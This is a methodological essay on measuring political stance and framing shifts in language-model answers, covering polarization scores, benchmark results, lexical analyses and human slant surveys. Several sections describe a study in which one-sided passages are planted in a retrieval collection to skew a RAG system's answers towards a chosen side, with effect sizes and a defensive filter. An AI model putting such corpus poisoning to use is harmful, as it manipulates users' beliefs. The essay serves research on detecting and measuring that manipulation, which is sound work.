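$$\Delta\mathrm{PS}=\left|\mathrm{PS}(d)-\mathrm{PS}(d_{\text{ref}})\right|.$$

The reference can be a passage that people have labelled neutral, but the experiments use the output of the unattacked system. A later version keeps the sign.

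The first version also reports each shift as a percentage of the average absolute score in the baseline condition. This is questionable because zero has no fixed meaning on the axis. With the scores in the table, a shift of −0.21 points is 30% of the baseline score (0.21/0.71). PCA software commonly subtracts the passages' average first, which would leave the shift at −0.21 points but change the baseline score to 0.07, making the shift 300% of the baseline.

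### Results on WIKI-BALANCE

Wu and Saxena tested their attack on 452 questions from WIKI-BALANCE. Ziems, Held and colleagues built this collection to study whether search engines favour one side (*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, 2024). The topics come from Wikipedia's list of controversial articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote debate questions about them. The 4,662 ordinary documents are web pages that ranked in Google's top ten results in October 2023. About 72% of the political topics tied to a place concern English-speaking countries, so the results may not carry over to debates elsewhere.

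Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and GPT-4.1 each answered every question three times, using the same retrieved passages. Wu and Saxena warn that scores may still vary with the hardware, and they expect replications to show the same trends but not the same numbers.

The next table shows the first version's results with five one-sided passages added to the collection. Its values are percentages converted back into points by multiplying them by the baseline. "Negative" and "positive" are the two ends of the axis. The last two rows use the DeepSeek model on other collections of questions.

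| Answers | Baseline | Negative, reported | Negative, points | Positive, reported | Positive, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI-BALANCE, Llama-3-8B | 0.068 | 132% | 0.090 | 179% | 0.122 |
| WIKI-BALANCE, DeepSeek | 0.060 | 125% | 0.075 | 203% | 0.122 |
| WIKI-BALANCE, GPT-4.1 | 0.067 | 115% | 0.077 | 185% | 0.124 |
| Reddit-Dialogues | 0.026 | 35% | 0.009 | 31% | 0.008 |
| HotpotQA | 0.013 | 454% | 0.059 | 438% | 0.057 |

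HotpotQA has by far the highest percentages, but its absolute shifts are smaller than those on WIKI-BALANCE. For the negative end, HotpotQA's shift is 454% of a 0.013 baseline, or about 0.059, while WIKI-BALANCE's is 125% of 0.060, or about 0.075. The HotpotQA baseline also has a margin of error of ±85%, so it could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.024, which means the same 0.059 shift could be anywhere from about 250% to 3,000% of the baseline.

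The percentages also distort the comparison between models. GPT-4.1 shifted less than DeepSeek towards the negative end as a percentage, but slightly more in points. The three models' shifts towards the positive end are almost identical in points, although the percentages range from 179% to 203%.

Percentages understate how far DeepSeek's answers shifted relative to the retrieved passages, because the passages had a lower baseline score of 0.044. Towards the negative end, the passages' average score shifted by 0.113 points and the answers' by 0.075, or two thirds as far. As percentages of their baselines, these shifts are 257% and 125%, which makes the answers appear to have moved only about half as far. Towards the positive end, the passages shifted by 0.157 points and the answers by 0.122, or about three quarters as far.

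Adding even one passage shifted DeepSeek's answers by 0.040 points towards one end of the axis and 0.055 points towards the other. Adding ten passages instead of five made little difference. This makes sense because the system retrieves only five passages, and with five added, more than 90% of those retrieved were already one-sided.

The column heading may be wrong for some of the baselines. In another table, the HotpotQA baseline is −0.015, but an average of absolute scores can't be negative. It is probably an average of signed scores, in which positive and negative values cancel out. If the 0.013 is also a signed average, that would explain its small size and wide margin of error.

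Despite the formula, the researchers most likely averaged the signed shifts for each end of the axis and then dropped the sign, rather than averaging absolute differences. With one passage added, the positive shift on Reddit-Dialogues was 8% of 0.026, or 0.002, and random sampling alone would probably produce larger absolute differences than that. If they did average signed shifts, sampling noise would not inflate the results.

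### Evidence that the axis follows stance

To validate the score, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages from 50 questions on a seven-point scale from opposing to supporting. The average rank correlation between these ratings and the polarization scores was 0.91, up from 0.896 in an earlier version. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. With seven passages per question, swapping two or three pairs of neighbouring passages gives a correlation of roughly 0.91.

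PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis means support, so the average correlation depends on how the researchers orient each axis. If they always chose the orientation that made the correlation positive, the correlation for seven randomly ordered passages would still average about 0.33. The reported average is far above that, so the scores do follow GPT-5.2's ratings.

However, the ratings cover passages, while the study's main results are about model answers. Ordering passages that range from strong opposition to strong support is easier than detecting that a fairly balanced answer now leans slightly more to one side. A rank correlation also ignores distances, so it can't show that a shift of 0.10 is twice the change in stance of a shift of 0.05.

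The other weakness is that the score is checked against another language model, which may make the judging errors discussed in the previous section. Wu and Saxena say the score captures bias well if one takes GPT-5.2 as representative of how people would rank the passages. But if GPT-5.2 and the encoder both treat forceful language as a sign of strong opinions, they will agree with each other more than either would with human readers. A better test would have people rate the baseline and altered answers, and compare the changes in their ratings with the shifts in PS.

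Ziems and colleagues ran an earlier test that didn't need a judge. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write four documents for each side of 3,996 two-sided questions. For each question, they fitted an axis to the eight documents without using the side labels, split the documents into positive and negative scores, and checked whether the split matched the sides. They did this with 124 encoders. The best, sentence-t5-xl, which Wu and Saxena use, placed 95% of the documents on the correct side, and the worst placed 73%.

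These accuracies are inflated because, for each question, the researchers used the orientation of the axis that gave the higher accuracy. With that choice, random guessing on eight documents would score about 64%, not 50%. The median accuracy of 86% is still much higher than chance, but the worst encoder's accuracy is only a little higher than chance.

GloVe assigns a fixed embedding to each word, and averaging these over a document did surprisingly well for one of the simpler methods, reaching 88%, slightly above the median. The average ignores word order, so "taxes should rise, not fall" and "taxes should fall, not rise" get identical scores. Vocabulary alone seems to have been enough to separate most of the documents. This works when the two sides use different words, but a model's altered answer may use the same words as its baseline answer and reach a different conclusion.

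The documents in this test also argued for a side by design, which made stance an unusually large part of the variation between them. Their scores formed two separate clusters, while those of the real web pages formed a single bell-shaped cluster around zero. The web pages also had no side labels to check their scores against. A chatbot's answers are often closer to the middle, like the web pages, so the 95% figure probably overstates how well the method would classify them.

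A behavioural experiment provides some indirect support. Ziems and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of how one-sided a ranking of search results is, and tested whether it predicted changes in readers' opinions. For real web pages, it did in the 99 trials where the participant opened at least one result ($p=0.04$), but not across all 225 trials ($p=0.25$). People who open results may differ from those who don't, so the significant result is weaker evidence than one across all trials would be.

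### What else the axis can pick up

PCA finds the largest difference between the anchor passages, whatever that difference is. Suppose passages A and D in the example are long and formal, B and C are short and chatty, and this difference in style is four times as large as in the table. The variance at right angles to the old axis rises from 0.01 to 0.16, which is more than the 0.05 along it, so the first principal component becomes $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Relative to the average, A and D both score +0.40 and B and C both score −0.40, so the most supportive and most opposed passages get the same score.

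An unwanted feature can also coincide with stance. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a question about enforcing copyright against users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Passages from the entertainment industry's perspective contain more legal language, so a neutral encyclopedia article in legal language could appear to support the industry. Similarly, if an altered system prompt made a chatbot more formal, its answers could appear to shift in stance.

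Their correction removes the direction associated with the unwanted feature. They generate "distractor" documents that imitate the style and vocabulary of the anchor passages but answer a different question, and use these to find the direction $b$. Each embedding $x$ then becomes

$$\tilde x=x-(x\cdot b)\,b,$$

where $b$ has length 1, and the researchers fit the axis again. In the example, removing the direction $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ would bring back the original axis, with A and D at opposite ends. This works so neatly because style and stance are at right angles there. If supporters of one side really do write in a more legal style, removing that style also removes part of the difference in stance.

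Tone is a particular risk because people often express opposition to one thing by praising another. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) examined tweets with separate labels for tone and stance. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive in tone, but 63% opposed atheism. Training on stance labels doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), two trained models relied on emotional words, especially when the researchers added negative words to supportive texts. An axis fitted without labels has even less protection against this problem.

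PCA returns an axis even when a question has no opposing sides. HotpotQA consists of factual questions, such as whether two film directors had the same nationality. Wu and Saxena had a chatbot rewrite some of these as open-ended questions, and the one about the directors became a question about how their backgrounds shaped their films. Eight passages answering it will differ in some way, and PCA will find the largest difference, but it is hard to say what "for" and "against" would mean. The shift of 0.059 may reflect a change in emphasis or content rather than stance. Wu and Saxena describe the attack as skewing the framing of answers, and the score can't distinguish a change in framing from a change in stance.

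The encoder itself limits what the score can detect. Wu and Saxena point out that two texts can't differ more in PS than in their embeddings:

$$|\mathrm{PS}(d_1)-\mathrm{PS}(d_2)|\le\lVert E(d_1)-E(d_2)\rVert.$$

They call this property *local consistency* and consider it useful, since near-identical embeddings can't produce very different scores. But if an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "the government should ban this" and "the government should not ban this", their scores will also be nearly the same.

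A researcher can test for these problems. One test is to make some baseline answers shorter, more formal or more emotional without changing their stance, and check whether the score stays the same. Another is to reverse the conclusion while keeping the style and most of the words, which should produce a large shift. If the stylistic rewrites move the score about as much as the alteration under study does, the measured shift is weak evidence of a change in stance.

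With five added passages, Wu and Saxena's filter reduced DeepSeek's shift towards the negative end from 0.075 to about 0.019 points, and its shift towards the positive end from 0.122 to about 0.008. But the filter uses polarization scores to decide which passages to remove, so a smaller shift in those scores partly follows from the filter's design. Stance labels from human readers would show whether people also find the answers less one-sided.

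### Combining scores across questions

If $u$ maximises the variance, so does $-u$, and the sign the software returns is unrelated to support or opposition. A positive score may mean support on one question and opposition on the next. Wu and Saxena use those two words only to distinguish the sides. This isn't a serious problem in their study because every attack aims at a known end of the axis. A study of a new system prompt has no such target, and averaging the signed shifts over many questions would be meaningless unless the researcher first turned every axis the same way. To do this, the researcher needs only one anchor passage for each question that clearly supports the proposition, and flips the axis if that passage scores below the average.

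The signs in Wu and Saxena's results don't look random. If they were, the two ends of the axis should produce similar average shifts over 452 questions, but the positive shifts were larger for all three models. This may be because some PCA software flips each axis so that the passage furthest from the average has a positive score. The positive end would then be the more extreme one on most questions, and the difference would not indicate whether models are easier to push towards support.

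Averaging shifts across questions also mixes different units, because each question has its own axis. Suppose the average supporting and opposing passages are 0.40 apart on a question about carbon rules and 0.10 apart on one about school uniforms. A shift of 0.05 covers an eighth of the distance on carbon rules and half of it on uniforms, yet both count equally in the average. Dividing each shift by the distance between the sides would fix this. The researcher would need to know which side each anchor passage takes, which is easy if they ask for four passages on each side, as Ziems and colleagues did.

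The score also depends on the anchor passages. Eight points are very few for finding a direction among hundreds of dimensions, so another set of eight could give a noticeably different axis. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that someone who fits the axis to other passages may get different values and even opposite signs. Both conditions must therefore use the same axis. It would also help to repeat the analysis with several sets of anchor passages and report how much the shift varies. The anchor passages should be independent of any documents whose effect is being studied, or the axis could reflect the style of those documents.

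Scores from different encoders aren't interchangeable for the same reason, although comparisons based on them may be more stable than the scores. When Ziems and colleagues ranked search systems by how one-sided their results were, switching to a less accurate encoder gave a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.72.

### Shared axes and trained scales

A single axis for all topics would put every question on the same scale. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) embeds statements of belief using an encoder with additional training. On the first principal component of these embeddings, belief in God and opposition to abortion lie mostly on the negative side, while disbelief in God and support for abortion rights lie on the positive side. This broadly matches partisan divisions in public surveys. Position on such an axis is closer to ideology than to stance, because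 it depends on which beliefs tend to go together. Mentioning religion could move an answer about carbon rules along the axis even if its stance on the rules stayed the same.

Using more than one axis can separate disagreements that a single axis would combine. *Machine-Learning media bias* (2021) counted how often newspapers used particular phrases in 779,174 articles. For coverage of Black Lives Matter, the main axis matched the left-right spectrum. The word "riots" was about 60 times more frequent in the conservative outlet PJ Media than in the *New York Times*, which preferred "protests". The analysis also found an axis for a newspaper's attitude to the establishment. Phrase counts need a lot of text, so this approach would be better for comparing all baseline answers with all altered answers than for comparing individual pairs.

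Polarization scores can also have more than one dimension. Wu and Saxena suggest using additional principal components, as do Ziems and colleagues. If a model switches from recommending stricter carbon regulations to recommending a carbon tax, its answers might move very little along a single axis from support to opposition, but another axis could separate the two policies. The shift would then be a list of numbers, one for each axis, and the researcher would have to work out what each axis means.

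A researcher with labelled examples can train the embeddings to reflect stance. *TATA* (2023) does this with *contrastive learning*, which moves texts with the same stance closer together and texts with different stances further apart. It reported the best results at the time on a standard test that included topics absent from training. Unlike PCA, this method needs labels, but it addresses PCA's main weakness, which is that the largest difference between texts may have nothing to do with stance.

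The model that writes the answers could in principle also provide a score for each one, through the output of the attention heads that Gurgurov and colleagues used to steer a model. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely offer for commercial chatbots. As with the other scales, a component that separates liberal from conservative texts may be responding to their topics or vocabulary, so its scores would need the same tests with rewritten answers.

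## Changes of framing when the stance stays the same

Since a polarization score can't separate a change of framing from a change of stance, a researcher has to measure framing on its own.

### Two answers with the same verdict

Suppose a model gives this answer to the question about stricter carbon rules in the baseline condition:

> Stricter rules would reduce flood damage, improve air quality and encourage investment in new plants. They would also raise costs for steelmakers. On balance, governments should adopt them.

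In the altered condition it gives this one:

> Stricter rules would cripple steelmakers, destroy jobs in small towns and push up household bills. Some campaigners claim the rules might reduce flood damage. On balance, governments should adopt them.

Both answers recommend the rules, so a judge with three labels gives each a 2, and the signed shift is zero. But their individual features differ a lot.

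| Feature | Baseline answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side that comes first | For | Against |
| Reasons for | 3 | 1 |
| Reasons against | 1 | 3 |
| Reasons for with a hedge ("might") | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Reasons for attributed to someone ("campaigners claim") | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Reasons against with a hedge or attribution | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Loaded terms ("cripple", "destroy") | 0 | 2 |
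| Stance label (0–2) | 2 | 2 |

The counts of reasons can go into a single balance score,

$$b=\frac{n_{\text{for}}-n_{\text{against}}}{n_{\text{for}}+n_{\text{against}}},$$

which runs from −1 (all reasons against) to +1 (all reasons for). Here it falls from +0.5 to −0.5, a signed shift of −1.0.

This is an extreme case, since the second verdict hardly follows from the reasons before it. In real answers, the features may also change in different directions. For example, an answer could give more reasons for the rules than before but attribute all of them to campaigners. Combining the features into one score would then require weights, and there is no obvious way to weigh a loaded term against a missing reason, so it seems better to report the features separately.

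*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models: What Is Said and How It Is Said* (Bang, Chen, Lee and Fung, 2024) was an early attempt to score separately the content of a model's text on issues such as reproductive rights and its style, meaning how positive or negative the wording was. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work.

### Frames, reasons and words

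Researchers who study news coverage often sort passages into *frame categories*, which describe the kind of consideration a passage raises. The Policy Frames Codebook (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) has 15 of these, including economics, morality, fairness, and health and safety. In the baseline answer above, two of the four reasons are economic (investment and costs) and two concern health and safety (floods and air). In the altered answer, three are economic and one concerns health and safety. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25.

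Frame categories show when the subject matter changes, but not which side benefits. For example, the claims that new rules would "encourage investment" and that they would "destroy jobs" are both economic, but they support opposite sides. A study of one-sided framing therefore needs to record which side each frame supports as well as its category.

Counting arguments records which side each one supports, but someone has to decide what counts as one argument. "Higher costs for firms and households" could be one reason or two. Using the same rule in both conditions matters more than finding a perfect one. Counting the words given to each side avoids this problem, but it gives a long-winded reason more weight than a concise one.

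Lexical measures need no judgment about individual answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) borrows a method from research on news media and compares the language of AI systems with that of Republican and Democratic legislators in the US Congress. A simple version gives each term a weight,

$$w=\log\frac{\text{rate among Republicans}}{\text{rate among Democrats}},$$

and averages the weights of the terms in an answer. A model that switches from "estate tax" to "death tax" would move towards the Republican end even if it still supported the tax. However, the score can also move when an answer merely mentions a subject that one party talks about more.

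### Lexical multidimensional analysis of COVID-19 articles

*Lexical multidimensional analysis* (LMDA) finds combinations of words that tend to occur in the same texts, which an expert then interprets, without starting from known political groups. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Nunes Delfino et al., 2026) uses LMDA to study whether a RAG system passes on the ideological discourse of its documents.

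Their collection has about 1,100 scientific articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, a follow-up by Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), lists 116 of them as "controversial", meaning they promote treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. It lists the other 991 as "endorsed", meaning they follow international scientific standards.

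The analysis first finds keywords that are unusually frequent in one group compared with the other. It then looks for words that often occur within four words of a keyword, and measures how strongly the two go together with the LogDice score,

$$D=14+\log_2\frac{2f_{xy}}{f_x+f_y},$$

where $f_{xy}$ is how often the words occur together and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are how often each occurs at all. The researchers required a score of at least 7, which means that the fraction has to be at least 1/128. If "patients" occurs 1,000 times and "hospitalized" 280 times, they need to occur together at least five times. Taking the 500 strongest pairs from each group gives the small controversial group as many pairs as the large endorsed one.

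For each article, the analysis records only whether each of the 1,000 pairs is present. Factor analysis then groups pairs that tend to appear in the same articles, and each group becomes a dimension with a positive and a negative pole. The researchers kept five factors with an eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for) above 35, which means each accounts for more than 3.5% of the total variation if all 1,000 pairs went into the calculation. An expert read the articles with extreme scores and named the dimensions. The experiments used the three dimensions that separated the two groups of articles most clearly.

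Some of these dimensions reflect topic at least as much as ideology. The first runs from articles that endorse hydroxychloroquine to articles on the pandemic's effects on mental health. The positive pole of the second, "research ethics", includes language about data availability, liability and the publication process, much of which resembles standard journal notices. Salari and colleagues warn that opposite poles don't necessarily represent opposite ideologies.

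Four models answered 36 questions five times each, with and without passages from the five most typical articles at the relevant pole. The researchers joined all the answers for a pole into one text and measured its cosine similarity to the pole's reference articles, once with embeddings and once with word frequencies. They also tried an "enhanced" prompt, which described the ideology and told the model to reflect it. The table averages the published scores over the four models and six poles.

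| Measure and prompt | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, regular | 0.772 | 0.825 | +0.053 |
| Embeddings, enhanced | 0.732 | 0.836 | +0.104 |
| Word frequencies, regular | 0.755 | 0.800 | +0.045 |
| Word frequencies, enhanced | 0.727 | 0.820 | +0.093 |

Retrieval made the answers more similar to the articles in every row. The differences between scores with and without retrieval roughly double under the enhanced prompt, and Salari and colleagues conclude that this prompt strengthens the effect. But with embeddings, about four fifths of the increase comes from a lower score without retrieval, while the score with retrieval rose by only 0.011.

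The significance tests are reported confusingly. All four p-values are below 0.05, yet the text describes one result as not significant and the table marks a different one as not significant. The weakest result is for word frequencies with the regular prompt ($F=4.32$, $p=0.043$). Treating the 24 published scores without retrieval and the 24 with retrieval as unrelated groups reproduces this $F$. A paired comparison that first averages over the four models leaves only six differences, one per pole, and still gives a p-value of about 0.02. The increase in similarity is therefore fairly secure, but it isn't clear that the increase reflects ideology.

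An example from the same study gives reason to doubt it. When asked about hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin without retrieval, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that rigorous trials had found no benefit. With the enhanced prompt, still without retrieval, it wrote that the combination "can be an effective treatment option". The answer had moved toward the articles that promote the treatment, yet Gemini's similarity to the pole for such articles fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with embeddings and from 0.66 to 0.63 with word frequencies. These scores cover all the questions for that pole, so other answers may have moved differently. Still, a measure of ideological alignment should probably not fall when a model starts to endorse the disputed treatment.

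A likely explanation is that both measures respond mostly to vocabulary and topic. An answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine uses many of the same words as one that recommends it. The word-frequency measure is meant to give less weight to words that are common across a collection, but the researchers computed the weights from only two texts at a time, the answers and the reference articles. Any word that occurs in both therefore gets the same rarity weight, whether it is "patients" or "ivermectin". Comparing each answer with both groups of articles and subtracting one similarity from the other would remove part of what the answers share with COVID-19 research in general.

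The follow-up study varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. With retrieval and the enhanced prompt, similarity was lowest at 0.1 and highest at 0.5. The effect was statistically significant for every measure but small. On the embedding measure, Qwen2.5's scores stayed between about 0.85 and 0.864. Salari and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to stay neutral and not reflect the ideology it had been shown. This lowered similarity, most of all on the word-frequency measure, so the model's choice of words changed more than its subject matter. They acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough to assess ideology and that human evaluation may be necessary.

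### Comparing answers side by side

Blind pairwise comparison measures shifts more directly. A judge or human reader sees the baseline and altered answers to the same question, without knowing which is which, and picks the one more favourable to the proposition. If the alteration has no effect, the altered answer should win about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. With 100 untied comparisons, the result is significant at the 5% level if the altered answer wins at least 61 or at most 39. Since judges may prefer whichever answer comes first, each pair should appear in both orders.

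This method can detect differences that a three-level label misses, and the judge doesn't need to agree with anyone on where neutral is. But it measures how consistently the answers differ, not how much. If the altered answer always contains one extra loaded word, the judge might pick it 95% of the time even though the change is slight. Asking separate questions, such as which answer gives opponents more space, would at least show what the judge is responding to.

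AI developers have built related tests for their own products. The one in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also uses pairs, but of requests. A model might get one request to argue for the Democratic position on healthcare and another to argue for the Republican one, and a grader compares the two answers. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes.

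The main measure, *even-handedness*, is whether both answers are similarly helpful, with comparable depth and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. The test also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
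|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged opposing perspectives almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it was far less even-handed. A model can acknowledge opposing views in its essays for both sides and still write a much better essay for one of them. The comparison between developers is somewhat uneven because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

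Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including for its own answers. On individual pairs, it agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time about whether the answers were even-handed, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models are consistent with each other, but they could be making the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one mistake they didn't share. On a subsample of 250 prompts, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

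The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader compares the model's answers to a liberal and a conservative request, and either picks the better one or rates them as similar. Suppose the answers are similar in 89% of pairs, the liberal request gets the better answer in 8%, and the conservative request does in 3%. The model would be 89% even-handed, with a net lean of 5 points towards the liberal side. If a changed system prompt reversed the 8% and the 3%, even-handedness would stay at 89% while the lean moved by 10 points. Anyone using the test to measure a shift should therefore keep the grader's choices as well as the summary score.

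Later results from Anthropic's models suggest that the three measures can move separately. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on even-handedness, compared with 97.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. It acknowledged opposing perspectives slightly more often (47.0% compared with 43.9%), but it also refused more often (13.5% compared with 4.0%). A test of opposing perspectives alone would have shown an improvement. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system cards that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7, and that Claude Sonnet 5 is similar to earlier models on bias and integrity overall.

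OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from single answers instead of pairs. About 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each with five wordings that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
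- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a valid reason

The third is closest to stance, while most of the others concern framing and tone. The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

The highest scores for the two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports about 30% less bias for GPT-5. The most common problems were opinions in the model's own voice, one-sided coverage and escalation. Emotionally charged liberal prompts affected objectivity the most, more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so we can infer little from this estimate about political answers.

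Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero, so a score of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself. The difference between a baseline and an altered condition is more informative. The score also doesn't show the direction of the bias, so an answer that favours liberals could get the same score as one that favours conservatives. The test leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover changes caused by fetched documents.

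### Whether framing alone changes beliefs

Wu and Saxena argue that most open debates have one main line of disagreement, for or against, and that the choice of evidence, rhetoric and style affects only how an answer expresses its side. They write that changing these without changing the side is "unlikely to produce a systematic change in user belief". If they are right, measuring changes of framing matters much less. Their claim supports their decision to measure a single axis, but they cite no evidence for the claim, and their experiments measure answers, not beliefs.

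One of Wu and Saxena's own examples makes the claim harder to accept. Asked whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, the unattacked system describes an established safety record from trials and millions of doses. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine "generally considered safe" but adds that it has raised concerns among some experts about fatigue and long-term side effects. Both answers could reasonably be labeled "safe", and they differ mostly in hedging, attribution and choice of evidence. Yet Wu and Saxena present the manipulated answer as one that could contribute to vaccine hesitancy.

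Research on people also suggests that framing can change their choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

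Framing also affects people's answers on political issues, though the versions compared are less exactly equivalent. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed people different news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw a story about free speech were more willing to tolerate the rally than those who saw one about public order.

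However, Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), found that opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. Many chatbot answers present both sides, so a moderate change in emphasis may have less effect than a one-sided news story. The participants in these experiments also didn't read an explicit recommendation, and a chatbot's recommendation might outweigh the framing of its reasons.

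The word "systematic" may account for part of the disagreement. If framing varies at random from one answer to the next, its effects on different readers should mostly cancel, and Wu and Saxena are probably right. But if an altered system prompt makes every answer about carbon rules begin with lost jobs, there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel. Given the experiments with people, it would be unwise to assume that such a change is harmless, but those experiments don't show how large its effect would be. To measure that, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to answers with the same verdict but different framing, then compare the readers' opinions and their ratings of slant.

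### Other explanations for a change in framing

A shift in framing may reflect better evidence. If a document collection gains a large trial that finds no benefit from a drug, the system's answers should give more reasons against the drug and hedge the reasons for it. Giving both sides equal space would make the answers worse. A researcher can ask experts who haven't seen the answers whether the new documents justify a change. The researcher can also add equally good documents for the other side and see whether the framing moves as far in the opposite direction.

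Answer length is an easier problem to overlook. In the follow-up study by Salari and colleagues, answers with the enhanced prompt averaged about 151 tokens without retrieval and 260 to 269 with it. Longer answers have room for more reasons, hedges and loaded terms, so rates and shares are safer than counts. For example, if an answer with four reasons for a proposal and two against doubles in length and in both counts, the difference between the sides grows from two to four, but the balance score $b$ stays at 1/3.

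Even some ratios depend on length. The same study found that answers with retrieval had lower lexical diversity, measured as the number of different words divided by the total. This ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The answers with retrieval were about 110 tokens longer, which could explain at least part of the result. Comparing excerpts of equal length would help control for this.

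Retrieved text can also change an answer's wording through imitation. A model that reads five passages about "illegal immigrants" may use the phrase without giving the passages' arguments more weight. To test for this, a researcher can replace the contested terms in the passages with neutral ones and leave the arguments unchanged. If the loaded terms disappear from the answers and the balance of reasons returns to its baseline, the original change was mostly copying. The source of the phrase may not matter to a reader, but it affects the choice of remedy, because replacing a few terms is easier than finding a more balanced set of documents.

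Testing many features produces chance findings, just as testing many topics does. Checking ten features on 20 topics makes 200 tests. The corrections described earlier apply here, provided the researcher counts every feature examined and not just the ones in the final table. Alternatively, the researcher can look for interesting features on half of the questions and test only those features on the other half.

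Each feature also needs its own noise floor, which is how often that feature differs between two runs of the unaltered model. If the unaltered model is equally likely to begin with either side, two baseline runs will differ in which side comes first on about half of the questions, so a change on half of the questions after an alteration would be no evidence of an effect. Loaded terms may hardly vary between baseline runs, and then a change on even a tenth of the questions could be meaningful.

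## What readers perceive and how far their opinions move

Counts of reasons and loaded terms describe an answer, but they don't measure its effect on readers. To measure that, researchers have to ask people, and they can ask about two things. *Perceived slant* is how far readers think an answer favours one side. *Opinion change* is how far readers' own views move after reading it.

### Why a stance score can't replace either measure

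Answers with the same stance label can be framed very differently, as the two about carbon rules were, and readers may well find one more slanted than the other. The label also doesn't show which political side a stance belongs to. In the United States, readers tend to see support for abolishing the death penalty as left-wing and support for school vouchers as right-wing, although each counts as support for its proposition.

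How far opinions move depends on the reader even more than perceived slant does. Someone who already gives a proposal the highest possible rating can't rate it any higher, and someone who knows the subject well may not change their opinion at all. A reader who notices a slant may also discount the answer, so the shift that readers notice most isn't necessarily the one that changes their opinions most.

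### Ten thousand Americans rate 24 models

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study of perceived slant that covered 30 political questions and 24 models from eight companies. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they wanted answers like those typical users might see, and they added some prompts that participants suggested. The participants compared anonymised answers head to head and judged their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) puts the total at 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, or 18 per person.

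On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Participants' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

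The most informative result is that Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant in the answers. The distance between readers' own views and the answers might explain why Republicans saw one, but it less easily explains why Democrats did. The parties agreed more on the slant's direction than on its size, since Republicans perceived a stronger one.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with the major models available by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats saw it in three of the five models shown. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the strongest perceived slant, whereas xAI had come second in the first run. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because the models had changed between the runs, but perceived-slant scores need to be reported with the date they were measured.

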